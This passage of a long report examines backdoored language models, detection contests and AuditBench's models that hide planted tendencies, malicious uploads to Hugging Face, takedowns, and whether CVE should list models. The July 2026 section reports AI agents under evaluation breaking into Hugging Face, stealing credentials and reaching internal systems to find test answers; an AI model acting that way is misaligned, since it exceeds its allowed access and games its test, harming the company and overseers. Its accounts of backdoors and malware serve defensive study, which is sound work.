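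The two leading entries relied on comparing the five models with one another. Poisoning had moved the embeddings of each model's trigger tokens unusually far, which let the winners narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having related models with different backdoors, which someone with a single suspicious download doesn't have. They also leave open whether a lower rate of poisoning would make the trigger strings harder to find.

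Finding a string that defeats a model's safety training doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Zou and colleagues had already shown that a search can find strings that do this in models nobody has tampered with. On the fourth model, the winners found a string that had more effect than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. The first model was especially fragile, since even random strings lowered its average score from 2.78 to −0.50.

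### Releases in 2026

Jane Street, a trading firm, released a much harder test in February 2026. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes receiving a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model and three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants got the complete weights, and those who couldn't run the large models could use them online. The organisers disclosed that the models had backdoors but kept the triggers secret.

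According to tushard's summary of the official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. Kruger (2026) contradicts this summary in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claiming to have solved all three.

The first large model's backdoor was harmless. When a user entered a grid from the Game of Life, in which cells live or die by fixed rules, the model worked out the next grid. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another contestant's account, describes one way to find the backdoor. The contestant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3 weights from the altered ones, looked up which tokens were most closely connected with the difference, and gave the list to another language model, which suggested patterns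 to try. As in the 2024 contest, the method needed related models for comparison.

The contest also showed how hard it is to make a backdoor precise. Jane Street meant the warm-up model to respond to the opening digits of pi by spelling out the golden ratio, another mathematical constant, but it often did so when a user merely mentioned pi.

Contestants found many odd behaviours that nobody had planted. tushard noticed that adding a line with the current year to the system prompt could make the first large model write a less secure login function that checked passwords in plain text. This happened with 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030, but not 2026. A line saying "Hello" had the same effect, but "bananas" didn't. The effect was repeatable and unrelated to the Game of Life. Without Jane Street's answer, someone could easily have reported it as a backdoor. CrowdStrike had no such answer to check against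 when it studied DeepSeek-R1.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released more models with a wider range of behaviours. Each of its 56 language models has one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't disclose it when asked. These tendencies don't necessarily need a trigger, so "compromised" is a safer description of the models than "backdoored". The collection is large enough to compare ways of hiding a behaviour. Models trained on made-up documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour itself.

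### What to publish

| What the researchers publish | Case for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| A paper only | Nobody can download a harmful model from them | Nobody else can test the same files |
| Code without the altered weights | Others can repeat the method | Attackers can run it too, and retraining produces a different file |
| Labelled weights | Defenders can compare their tools on identical files | Copies may lose the label, and someone may use one by accident |
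| An unlabelled upload to a live hub | It tests the hub and its users under real conditions | It deceives people who never agreed to take part |

Withholding the weights makes most sense when the planted behaviour is dangerous in itself. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports overall attack results "rather than releasing a deployed harmful system". This denies attackers a finished model, but the protection is limited because a skilled attacker can follow any explanation of the attack that is good enough for other scientists.

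Haselhorst and colleagues released the code for their detection method but understandably withheld their harmful models and the data that contained the triggers. One of these models writes sexist text, and another becomes romantically manipulative when a user admits to emotional distress. They also tested their method on four backdoored models that other people had published, including two from the 2024 competition. They caution that the backdoors they made themselves may be easier to detect than ones found elsewhere. This is a good argument for somebody to release backdoored weights, since testing a detection tool only on its inventors' own backdoors is a weak test.

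The main risk of releasing labelled weights is accidental reuse. The label is on the model's page or in its name, so it can be lost when someone copies the weights to another account or converts them to another format. Since so many models on Hugging Face have no model card, a copy without one wouldn't look unusual. The work of Kurita and colleagues suggests that a backdoor could survive in models that other people train from the copy. This is plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of anyone putting one of these research models into a product by mistake.

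To reduce the risk, the 2024 organisers made entrants confirm that they knew the models could produce harmful content and would use them only for research. This doesn't bind someone who gets the files from a third party. Rando and colleagues argue that a small Llama 2 model can give little help with illegal activities beyond what is already online, but this argument gets weaker as researchers release more capable models. Jane Street's harmless Game of Life backdoor is a better safeguard for a model with 671 billion parameters, because anyone who uses it by accident will probably only be confused.

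Researchers can release labelled weights while keeping the trigger secret. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* did this with its models. Its organisers registered the answer in advance, so that they could not change it to suit the results, and promised to reveal it. They report that every published scanner they could run on the language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. These are the organisers' own tests, so the results deserve some caution until other people repeat them.

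Uploading a compromised model without a label is the hardest choice to defend. It can make a test more realistic, because a hub that expects a test may behave differently, and users who know that a model is compromised can't show whether they would have been fooled. But PoisonGPT gained little from deceiving users, because Huynh and Hardouin reported nothing about what users did. They could have tested whether Hugging Face's checks would catch the edit by arranging the upload with Hugging Face and blocking public downloads. They didn't need a public upload to edit the model or compare benchmark results. Labelled weights would work as well for almost everything that researchers want to learn from a compromised model.

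### Whether real attackers have done this

A web search found no documented case, up to October 2026, of a real attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a widely used public model, but the search was too brief to show that none exists.

Published lists of incidents can give the impression that attackers have altered popular models' weights, even when the entries alone don't establish it. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel from the security company Trend Micro, includes a table of real-world threats to open AI models. Its rows cover malicious uploads that compromised developers' machines, prompt injection, and a hijacked software package for PyTorch, among other threats. The closest match is a 2023 entry about tampering with models in online stores of packaged software. It mentions backdoored models but doesn't identify any model, attacker or victim.

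Security companies also describe demonstrations as attacks. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* warns about models with hidden triggers, says this "has already happened in the wild", and gives PoisonGPT as the example. PoisonGPT was on a live hub, but researchers put it there and announced it themselves. A catalogue needs to record who altered a model and why, or readers will count a demonstration as a crime.

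The malicious uploads that people catch are often much cruder. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by halaali198, describes what seems to be the upload with 108 downloads that Ali and Case reported. The upload was labelled as a Qwen2 language model but contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file.

Attackers have good reason to prefer hostile code to a backdoor in the weights, because the code runs as soon as someone loads the file. A backdoor works only if the victim uses the model and the model receives the trigger, which may take months or never happen.

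The lack of known cases could also mean that nobody has found them. Microsoft says that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. Jane Street's contestants knew that each model had a backdoor, and had the full weights and a clean original to compare, but still couldn't fully identify two of the three backdoors. An ordinary user with no reason to suspect a model is much less likely to find a backdoor. So the absence of reports is better evidence against clumsy backdoors, which activate on ordinary text, than against careful ones.

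Even a suspicious result in a popular model can be hard to interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for censorship of political topics in Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models from Chinese companies. Their method ranks groups of prompts by how unusually the model processes them, and a perfect ranking would score 1. On the more favourable of two measures, Qwen2.5 scored 0.54, while DeepSeek scored 0.22, barely above the 0.16 expected from a random order. The Qwen2.5 result suggests that training after the base model changed how the model handles these topics. Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because their comparison can't distinguish a planted behaviour from a side effect of training.

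## How malicious uploads are found, reported and removed

Hostile code is easier to prove than a backdoor in the weights, because an analyst can point to the instruction that does the harm. Security companies scan new uploads automatically, and their analysts read the code in anything the scanner flags. They report malicious files to the hub, which removes them. The companies then publish posts that name the repositories and list indicators of compromise, such as file hashes and server addresses, that people can look for on their own computers.

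Ordinary users can also report a repository in a public thread on the hub, though the quality of these reports varies. In the thread *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a file with the single word "Suspicious". A reply explained that the file was a 44-byte demonstration of a bug in a program that reads model files, and that its page described the bug and proposed a fix. Lionhearrtt answered, "My mistake." Security companies also have difficulty telling harmless demonstrations from malicious files, but on a larger scale, because researchers upload many files that run code only to prove that it can be done.

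### JFrog's hundred suspect models

In 2024 the software security company JFrog was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports around 100 malicious models, defined as those with "real, harmful payloads". (The "backdoor" in the title is remote access to the victim's computer, not behaviour planted in a model.) But the same post attributes most "malicious" payloads to researchers and bug-bounty hunters with seemingly legitimate purposes. One of its examples opens the calculator on a Mac. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, unless the post is attributing payloads from a wider group of uploads than those 100 models.

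Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*, a Russian news item about JFrog's findings, reports that most of the hundred models looked like harmless proofs of concept and that JFrog's researchers judged 10 to be truly malicious. This figure is second-hand, as JFrog's own text doesn't divide the models into attacks and proofs of concept. Another summary, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, reports that around 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell, which would be about 20 models. If both figures are right, JFrog must have counted some of the models that opened a reverse shell as proofs of concept.

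JFrog examined goober2, a model uploaded by a new user called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell to a server on KREONET, a South Korean research network. After the model disappeared from the hub, JFrog found the same code, with a different server address, in a model by a user called star23. That model's page had a warning not to download it. JFrog took the research network and the warning as signs that researchers might be responsible, but said researchers shouldn't publish attacks that connect to real servers. Users had complained about another of star23's models, and Hugging Face blocked it.

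JFrog set up an isolated decoy computer with fake secrets and connected it to the attacker's server. Nobody sent any commands, and the connection ended after a day. This is weak evidence of harmless intent, since an attacker might have recognised the decoy or not been paying attention. Zhao and colleagues later found ten of star23's models, with servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and suspected that attackers were using proxies to hide their location. The code shows what loading the file would do to a user, but not why someone uploaded it. A fair catalogue entry for goober2 would therefore describe a working attack and list the uploader's purpose as unknown.

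### Two models that the hub's scanner missed

In early 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, reported two models that each contained a reverse shell and that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like proofs of concept than part of a real campaign, because they didn't imitate a popular model. One had a name made entirely of zeros, which would have attracted few users.

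The files were packaged in an unusual way, which is probably why the scanner missed them. The packaging also stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, so a typical user was unlikely to run the code by accident.

ReversingLabs also noticed that both files were damaged. The hostile code came first in each file, so it could run before the loader reached the damage. The scanner stopped with an error at the damage and did not report the dangerous function. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless damaged file of its own, which wrote a line of text to the disk before loading failed.

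ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed its scanner to recognise threats in damaged files. The scanner change probably mattered more than the removal, since it applied to every later upload. ReversingLabs' post lists both repositories, two SHA-1 hashes for each and a server address, but no commit identifiers.

Other records of the case leave out some of this detail. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, calls the files malicious but doesn't mention that they looked like proofs of concept. It also dates the discovery to February 2025, by which time Hugging Face had removed the models.

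### The fake Privacy Filter

The best-known case of 2026 involved an imitation of a real model. OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to find and mask personal information in text, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a copy called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), says the copy's description was almost identical to OpenAI's, except that it told users to download the whole repository and run either a script called `loader.py` or a Windows batch file.

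The malicious code was in the script, and HiddenLayer reports no problem with the weights. When someone ran the script, it first produced fake training output to look genuine. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads that ended with an infostealer, a program that collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots and sent them to the attacker. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error.

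Because the command was on another site, the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository's revision or any file hash. A hash of `loader.py` identifies the script but not the program that a victim received. Insisting on safetensors wouldn't have protected anyone who ran the script.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits, which strongly suggests that most of the likes were fake. The evidence about the downloads is less direct, but someone who faked the likes had the same reason to fake the downloads. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many downloads were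 real.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. This script had a different hash, so a search for the first script's hash would not have found it. HiddenLayer connected the two scripts through the shared followers and the web address from which both fetched their command.

Some press reports left out the doubts about the download count. Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that criminals had used the fake repository to spread malware "to more than 240,000 computers". This counts every download as an infected computer, including fake downloads and those by Linux and macOS users.

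### How the advisory changed

HiddenLayer published the first version of its report on 7 May, before Hugging Face had removed the repository. Publication usually follows removal, but the fake was at the top of the trending list, and more people could have run it if HiddenLayer had waited. A much longer version, last updated early on 8 May, replaced the first.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
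| Repository | Online and trending | Removed by Hugging Face |
| Downloads | Over 200,000, "likely artificially inflated" | About 244,000, "almost certainly artificially inflated" |
| Repositories named | One | Seven |
| Advice to anyone who ran the script on Windows | Disconnect the computer from sensitive networks, change passwords and keys, run a full antivirus scan | Wipe the computer instead of trying to clean it, log in to nothing from it beforehand, change passwords and keys, move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet |

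A victim who followed the first version of the advice might have run a scan, found nothing and kept using an infected computer. A clean scan would have meant little, because the malware set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore it and tried to disable other Windows malware detection. The later version also warns that stolen browser cookies can let an attacker into an account without its password or a second login check.

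HiddenLayer gives the time of the last update but doesn't list the changes. A team that saved the first version would have to compare the two texts to learn that the advice had changed. The warning about inflated downloads also moved from the opening paragraph to near the end of the analysis, and the later version's summary omits it.

### A count across the whole hub

Company posts concentrate on striking cases, so they are a poor guide to how common malicious models are. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure this with a tool called MalHug. It ran for more than three months at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, on a copy of Hugging Face kept on the company's own systems. They left out models with restricted access and examined the remaining 705,991, along with 176,386 datasets.

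MalHug first extracts code from the model files without running it and picks out functions that could do harm. It then checks whether information from a sensitive source, such as the computer's settings, can reach a risky destination, such as a network connection. It also compares the code with patterns typical of malware. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

Scanners need to do more than flag risky functions, because these functions also have harmless uses. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses in model files of `getattr`, a Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe. They inspected these uses and found none that were malicious. A scanner that reported every use as an attack would have raised so many false alarms that real attacks would have been hard to find.

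MalHug found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800, and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used a Keras feature that lets a model include custom code. Ali and Case found a higher rate in 2026, about one in 2,600, but the difference doesn't show that attacks became more common. They scanned newly uploaded models over six weeks, while the mirror also contained years of older uploads from which Hugging Face had already removed some malware.

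The same problem affects a trend that Zhao and colleagues report. The malicious uploads they found dated from March 2022 to June 2024, with the largest shares in the last two quarters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacks were becoming more frequent or more sophisticated. But Hugging Face had had more time to find and remove older uploads, so some of the increase may be due to those removals.

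The 91 also seem to include proofs of concept, which Zhao and colleagues list among the main types of behaviour they found, though they don't say in the text how many there were. To illustrate how MalHug extracts code, they use a model from an account called MustEr, which JFrog's own researchers also used to upload a test model.

MalHug could also have missed attacks. Zhao and colleagues had no reliable collection of known malicious models to measure its error rate against, and acknowledge that their list of dangerous functions may be incomplete. In model repositories, MalHug examined model files but not ordinary scripts, so it would probably have missed the fake Privacy Filter. The figure of 91 is best read as a count of suspicious models of certain types that were still available, some of them probably harmless.

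Unlike most companies, Zhao and colleagues published all the malicious files they found. This lets other researchers check the team's judgments after the originals disappear from the hub, but it also keeps working malware in circulation.

### What happens when the hub removes a model

Hugging Face does not remove everything its scanners flag. JFrog noted in 2024 that the hub marked suspicious pickle files as unsafe but still let people download them. Hugging Face's content policy bans malicious code. According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policies, it also bans incentives for manipulating the hub's metrics, such as rewards for likes. Hugging Face can respond to violations by disabling access to the content, removing it or suspending the account. ConductAtlas also notes that the terms of service let Hugging Face remove content at its sole discretion and don't specify notice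 or appeal.

Removing a malicious model protects people who haven't yet downloaded it, but it also prevents other researchers from examining the files, the description and the commit history. A published hash lets them recognise a copy if they find one, but they can't reconstruct the file from it.

A researcher called Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious ones. Two had a Windows program hidden in the model file. On 26 November 2026, the attacker changed the chat template, which sets out how software presents a conversation to the model, so that the model would start each answer with a command to launch the hidden program. A repository's history is important because copies downloaded before that date don't have this template.

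News reports disagree about whether the earlier revision contained malware. 黃 describes the first files as completely clean in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that the malware was there from the first upload on 14 November, and that the attacker later added only the means of launching it. They also differ on how infection happened. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the suggested command, whereas HeadTopics implies that the malware ran once the software read the new template.

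Hugging Face had taken down all five repositories by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. A user who downloaded one of the models on 20 November can now check the original revision only if somebody kept a copy.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to publish a list of the malware it removes. The closest equivalent is a public collection of takedown notices it has received. These notices come from other people, so the collection may not include models that Hugging Face removed after its own scans.

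Some removals leave a public record. In a thread called *Malware*, a user reported a repository that stored commands for password-stealing malware, and someone replied, "we disabled the repo". People were still commenting there months later. But a thread like this mostly helps people who already know the repository's name, and someone who downloaded the files earlier has no particular reason to look for the thread.

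There is no sign that Hugging Face routinely contacts people who downloaded a malicious model before its removal. It couldn't reach all of them, because people can download public models without an account. HiddenLayer says it published its advisory for users who might have downloaded the fake before the takedown. If no security company had written about it, many of those users would probably never have received a warning.

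Attackers can upload the same malware again after it is removed. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a campaign in which attackers used Hugging Face to host malware for a fake antivirus app. After the first takedown, the same code appeared in a new repository under another name.

In a later campaign, JFrog found 3,501 malicious Spaces (apps and demos hosted on the hub) and 201 related model repositories, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. JFrog thinks the attackers expected each batch of pages to last only a couple of days and prepared the next one in advance. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces, but fast removal is less effective against attackers who have planned for it.

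### The July 2026 break-in

All these attackers used their own accounts. Someone who broke into the hub itself might be able to change a trusted publisher's files, and users could not detect the change by checking the publisher's name. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) attributes the incident to its own models, which it was evaluating at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a cybersecurity test.

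The agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines Hugging Face uses to process uploads. From there they obtained passwords and other credentials and reached several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" and describes the company's own software as "verified clean". The statement about hosted models is weaker because it depends on how thoroughly Hugging Face checked them, and the disclosure doesn't describe those checks.

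Hugging Face published a more detailed account on 27 July. As *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises it, the agents had reached a small set of source-code repositories and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had reached users through its software, but the summary cautions that this doesn't mean the agents lacked the access to release one. The finding mainly concerns the code that Hugging Face writes, not the models that other people upload.

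Tampering is less likely because the agents were apparently looking for test answers, and changing somebody's model wouldn't have helped them find any. A user can get better evidence about a particular model by comparing its current file hash with one recorded outside Hugging Face before 11 July, when the agents entered the company's production systems.

Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens, which let software act on behalf of an account, and to review recent activity. This is especially important for publishers, because an attacker with a publisher's token could upload a malicious revision under the publisher's name without any further access to Hugging Face's systems.

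## Why CVE, the main vulnerability register, rarely lists models

To find known flaws in their software, companies usually check it against CVE, mostly with security tools that automatically look up each installed program and its version. These checks almost never turn up a model from a public hub, even if researchers have published attacks on it or the hub has removed it as malware. One reason is that CVE is designed for flaws that a software maker can fix. Another is that the people who run CVE have struggled to agree on what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system.

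### How a flaw gets a number

More than 530 organisations can assign CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). These CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, include software makers, open-source projects, security researchers and national response teams. Each one has a defined scope, such as its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, set out roughly this process:

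1. The finder contacts the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the maker of the affected product.
2. The CNA decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides.
3. The CNA works out how many numbers to assign. Flaws that need separate fixes get separate numbers, while products that share the same flawed code share one.
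4. The CNA publishes a record within 72 hours of making the number public.
5. Anyone who disagrees with the decision or the record can dispute it.

CVE's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source.

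CVE-2026-78379, which appears in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, covers a flaw in Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents. An attacker could write a prompt that made one of the tools run Python code without the required human approval. The flaw affects versions before 0.8.5, and the remedy is to upgrade. Although the attack works through a prompt, the record lists the software that skipped the approval step, not the language model that processed the prompt.

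*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains why CVE numbers matter. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can match it to CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an upgrade. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws with CVE numbers. When US rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in that database. A serious, public flaw without a CVE number may therefore not be on anyone's list of things to fix.

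### What the rules do with each kind of finding

Applied to the kinds of finding described so far, the rules give roughly these results:

| Finding | Can it get a CVE number? |
|---|---|
| A loading library runs code that the user had not allowed | Yes, for the library |
| A repository that someone created to spread malware | No |
| A genuine model that an attacker altered to make it malicious | Yes, if the CNA chooses |
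| A backdoor that researchers planted for study | No |
| A model scanner fails to report a dangerous file | Sometimes, for the scanner |
| A weakness in a model as its maker released it | Unclear |

The transformers library flaw in GitLab's database is an easy case for CVE because the library failed to enforce its own `trust_remote_code` setting, and it has a maker, a range of affected versions and a fix. CNAs have been numbering flaws in machine-learning libraries for years. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2018-10055, a memory error in Google's TensorFlow.

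A hostile model file that exploits the transformers flaw has no error to correct, because its author meant it to run code. The CVE Program forbids CNAs from treating "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. Giving a CVE number only to the library makes sense here, because upgrading the library also blocks hostile files that nobody has found yet.

This reasoning fails when a hostile file doesn't exploit any flaw. Pickle allows function calls by design, and Python's documentation warns users about this. If a user turns on `trust_remote_code` and the repository's script is malware, the library has done what the user asked. The rules advise against assigning numbers to the consequences of a well-documented setting that an authorised user has changed, so neither the library nor the file is likely to get one. Since most of the malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found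 used pickle or a related format, much of the malware on model hubs probably never leads to a CVE entry.

A CNA may assign a CVE number if somebody has modified a genuine product to make it malicious. This would apply if an attacker had broken into OpenAI's account and added malware to the real Privacy Filter. But the fake version that HiddenLayer found was in a separate repository, and OpenAI's files were unchanged.

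Whether a scanner flaw should get a CVE number depends on why the scanner failed. The rules advise CNAs not to assign numbers to ways of evading "inherently imperfect" detection, since every scanner misses some threats. They make exceptions for a detection technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific flaw in how a tool implements a technique. The scanner failure that ReversingLabs reported in 2025 seems to fit the second exception, because Hugging Face's scanner would have recognised the dangerous function if the files had not been damaged. But a CVE entry would cover only the scanner's flaw, so the two malicious models would remain unlisted.

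CVE's rules leave almost no backdoored models to list. One rule allows numbers for modified products and mentions backdoors, so a poisoned model could qualify. But another forbids numbers for vulnerabilities created deliberately for education or research. This excludes the models from the 2024 competition, Jane Street's puzzle and AuditBench, and probably PoisonGPT. Nearly all known examples come from such projects, so a CVE search for backdoored models will probably find none, whether or not real attackers are planting backdoors.

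Weaknesses in unmodified models are the hardest to classify. Several rules favour listing them. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must not refuse a number only because the product uses AI. If a maker decides that its own model has a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree. A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number. But the rules also advise against numbering behaviour that has no effect on security. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues found make Llama 2 attempt harmful requests, which gives the attacker some text but no access to anyone's computer. Carlini and colleagues extracted private contact details from GPT-2, which is a better candidate for a number because exposing such details could harm confidentiality, although these came from public web pages.

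### NVIDIA's case for numbering the software

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers should generally go to the software that loads and runs a model. It sorts the problems proposed for model CVEs into flaws in that software, supply-chain problems such as tampered files, and statistical behaviour common to all models. In NVIDIA's view, only the first group belongs in CVE.

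NVIDIA bases its argument on a comparison with databases. In an attack called blind SQL injection, the attacker sends crafted queries through a website and extracts the database's contents a little at a time. The database answers each query correctly, and the fault is in the website, which should not have passed the queries on. NVIDIA thinks a model that misclassifies an altered stop sign is likewise not at fault, because it has applied its weights exactly as trained. The application around it should have restricted who could send inputs, watched for suspicious ones or checked the outputs.

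NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get its own number:

1. Has the model failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users identify and fix it?

CVE rarely lists models because a separate entry for each one would repeat the same warning without any guidance on what to do. Any model can leak training data or make mistakes on crafted inputs if an attacker has unrestricted access.

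The database comparison is imperfect because web developers can stop SQL injection by keeping users' input separate from the database's commands. By contrast, Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no trained model could withstand an attacker who knew its defences. Monitoring and filters can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Assigning the flaw to the application may therefore make developers responsible for a problem they can't fully solve.

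The second question also obscures some large differences between models. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues tuned on open models worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. A CVE record marks a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, so both models would be listed as "affected". A benchmark table is much more useful to someone choosing between models.

CrowdStrike's finding that political words in prompts made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code is a harder case for NVIDIA. The failure happens during the model's intended task, affects security, and seems to depend on how DeepSeek trained this particular model. Users could respond by choosing another model or removing the political words, so the finding arguably passes both tests. However, R1 also wrote some vulnerable code without those words, and it isn't clear how much less secure than normal a model's code must be before the difference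 counts as a vulnerability.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that has a reproducible backdoor because an attacker poisoned its training data. The poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track, so a CVE number may be justified. Even then, NVIDIA thinks that checks on where data and models come from will often work better.

The boundary of this exception is hard to justify. Huynh and Hardouin made PoisonGPT by editing the weights directly, without poisoned training data. NVIDIA counts tampered weights as a supply-chain problem and would keep them out of CVE. But a user who downloads a backdoored file faces the same risk whichever method the attacker used, and often can't tell which. It would be simpler to apply the exception to any specific file that somebody has shown to contain a planted backdoor.

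### Palo Alto Networks' case for a wider register

The security company Palo Alto Networks takes nearly the opposite position. Its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that CVE has concentrated on vulnerabilities and left out malicious components, such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It says this creates blind spots, because attacks on a model can stay hidden for long periods and most traditional security tools can't recognise them. The company would prefer to add AI risks to established systems such as CVE, because organisations already use them. It also supports the White House AI Action Plan's proposal for a centre where US organisations would share information about threats to AI.

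This is a reasonable account of how security teams work. Keller, who works for the security software vendor Zafran, adds in *No CVE, no problem* that without a common register, reports are scattered across blogs, code repositories and separate advisories, and suppliers use different names for the same problem. Scanners also have no common list of problems to check for.

But Palo Alto Networks gives no example of a backdoored model that harmed users because CVE hadn't listed it, and doesn't explain what a CVE record for such a model would contain. It also slightly understates CVE's scope, because a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may already assign an ID to a genuine product that someone has made malicious.

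The existing process would be awkward for malicious uploads in any case. A CNA normally gives the maker of a product the first chance to assign a number, or at least tries to notify them, but the maker of a malicious model is the attacker. A record should also list the version that contains the fix, and a file written to steal passwords will never have one. Volume would be another problem, since a campaign like the one JFrog found can produce thousands of short-lived pages.

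Both companies have a commercial interest in whether CVE covers models. NVIDIA publishes AI models, so it would face fewer CVE entries if the register covered only software. It would still face some under its own proposal, because it also makes software that runs models, and flaws in its Triton Inference Server have received CVE numbers. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and a longer official list of AI threats would give customers more reasons to buy them.

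NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks both treat a deliberately backdoored model as something people should track. NVIDIA is more convincing about unmodified models, because giving each one a separate CVE number would add little. Palo Alto Networks is right that malicious files need a public list, but the case for putting them in CVE is weaker. A separate register of malicious files could list each one by its hash with advice to delete it, and would not need a fix or the maker's cooperation.

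### A thought experiment from 2020

Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center tried to work out what would happen if CNAs did number flaws in machine learning. The center helps researchers and software makers coordinate the disclosure of flaws and is itself a CNA. They considered two versions, numbering the algorithms used to train models and numbering the trained models themselves.

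Spring and colleagues' example for algorithms was gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights during training. The center had already published a notice that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers. Their example for models was a T-shirt pattern, designed by other researchers, that stopped two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2, from recognising the person wearing it. Spring and colleagues jokingly called this flaw "CVE-tee".

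If CVE listed these flaws, discovery would hardly change, because researchers were already finding them. Academics had published more than 1,900 papers on such attacks since 2014, and many of those academics would count as vulnerability researchers. The register would change more. All trained models were vulnerable to a well-informed attacker, so every released model would have at least one open CVE.

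Reporting would get harder if CVE listed models. To record the T-shirt flaw properly, somebody would have to identify every version of the two detectors, which people had rebuilt in several programming frameworks and trained further. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred model CVEs a year. If each affected derivative needs its own entry, that estimate now looks far too low, because Hugging Face alone hosts millions of models.

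CNAs and security teams also use a severity score called CVSS, which runs up to 10 and assumes a reasonable worst case. This works for a web server, whose uses are fairly predictable, but an algorithm could be in a photo album or a self-driving car. When Spring and colleagues scored the gradient-descent flaw, they assumed that an attacker could exploit it over a network, without a password, and cause a car to crash. The flaw scored 10.0. They expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9.0 for the same reason. If nearly every model is critical, the score doesn't help anyone decide what to deal with first. They blamed the scoring system more than the idea of numbering models.

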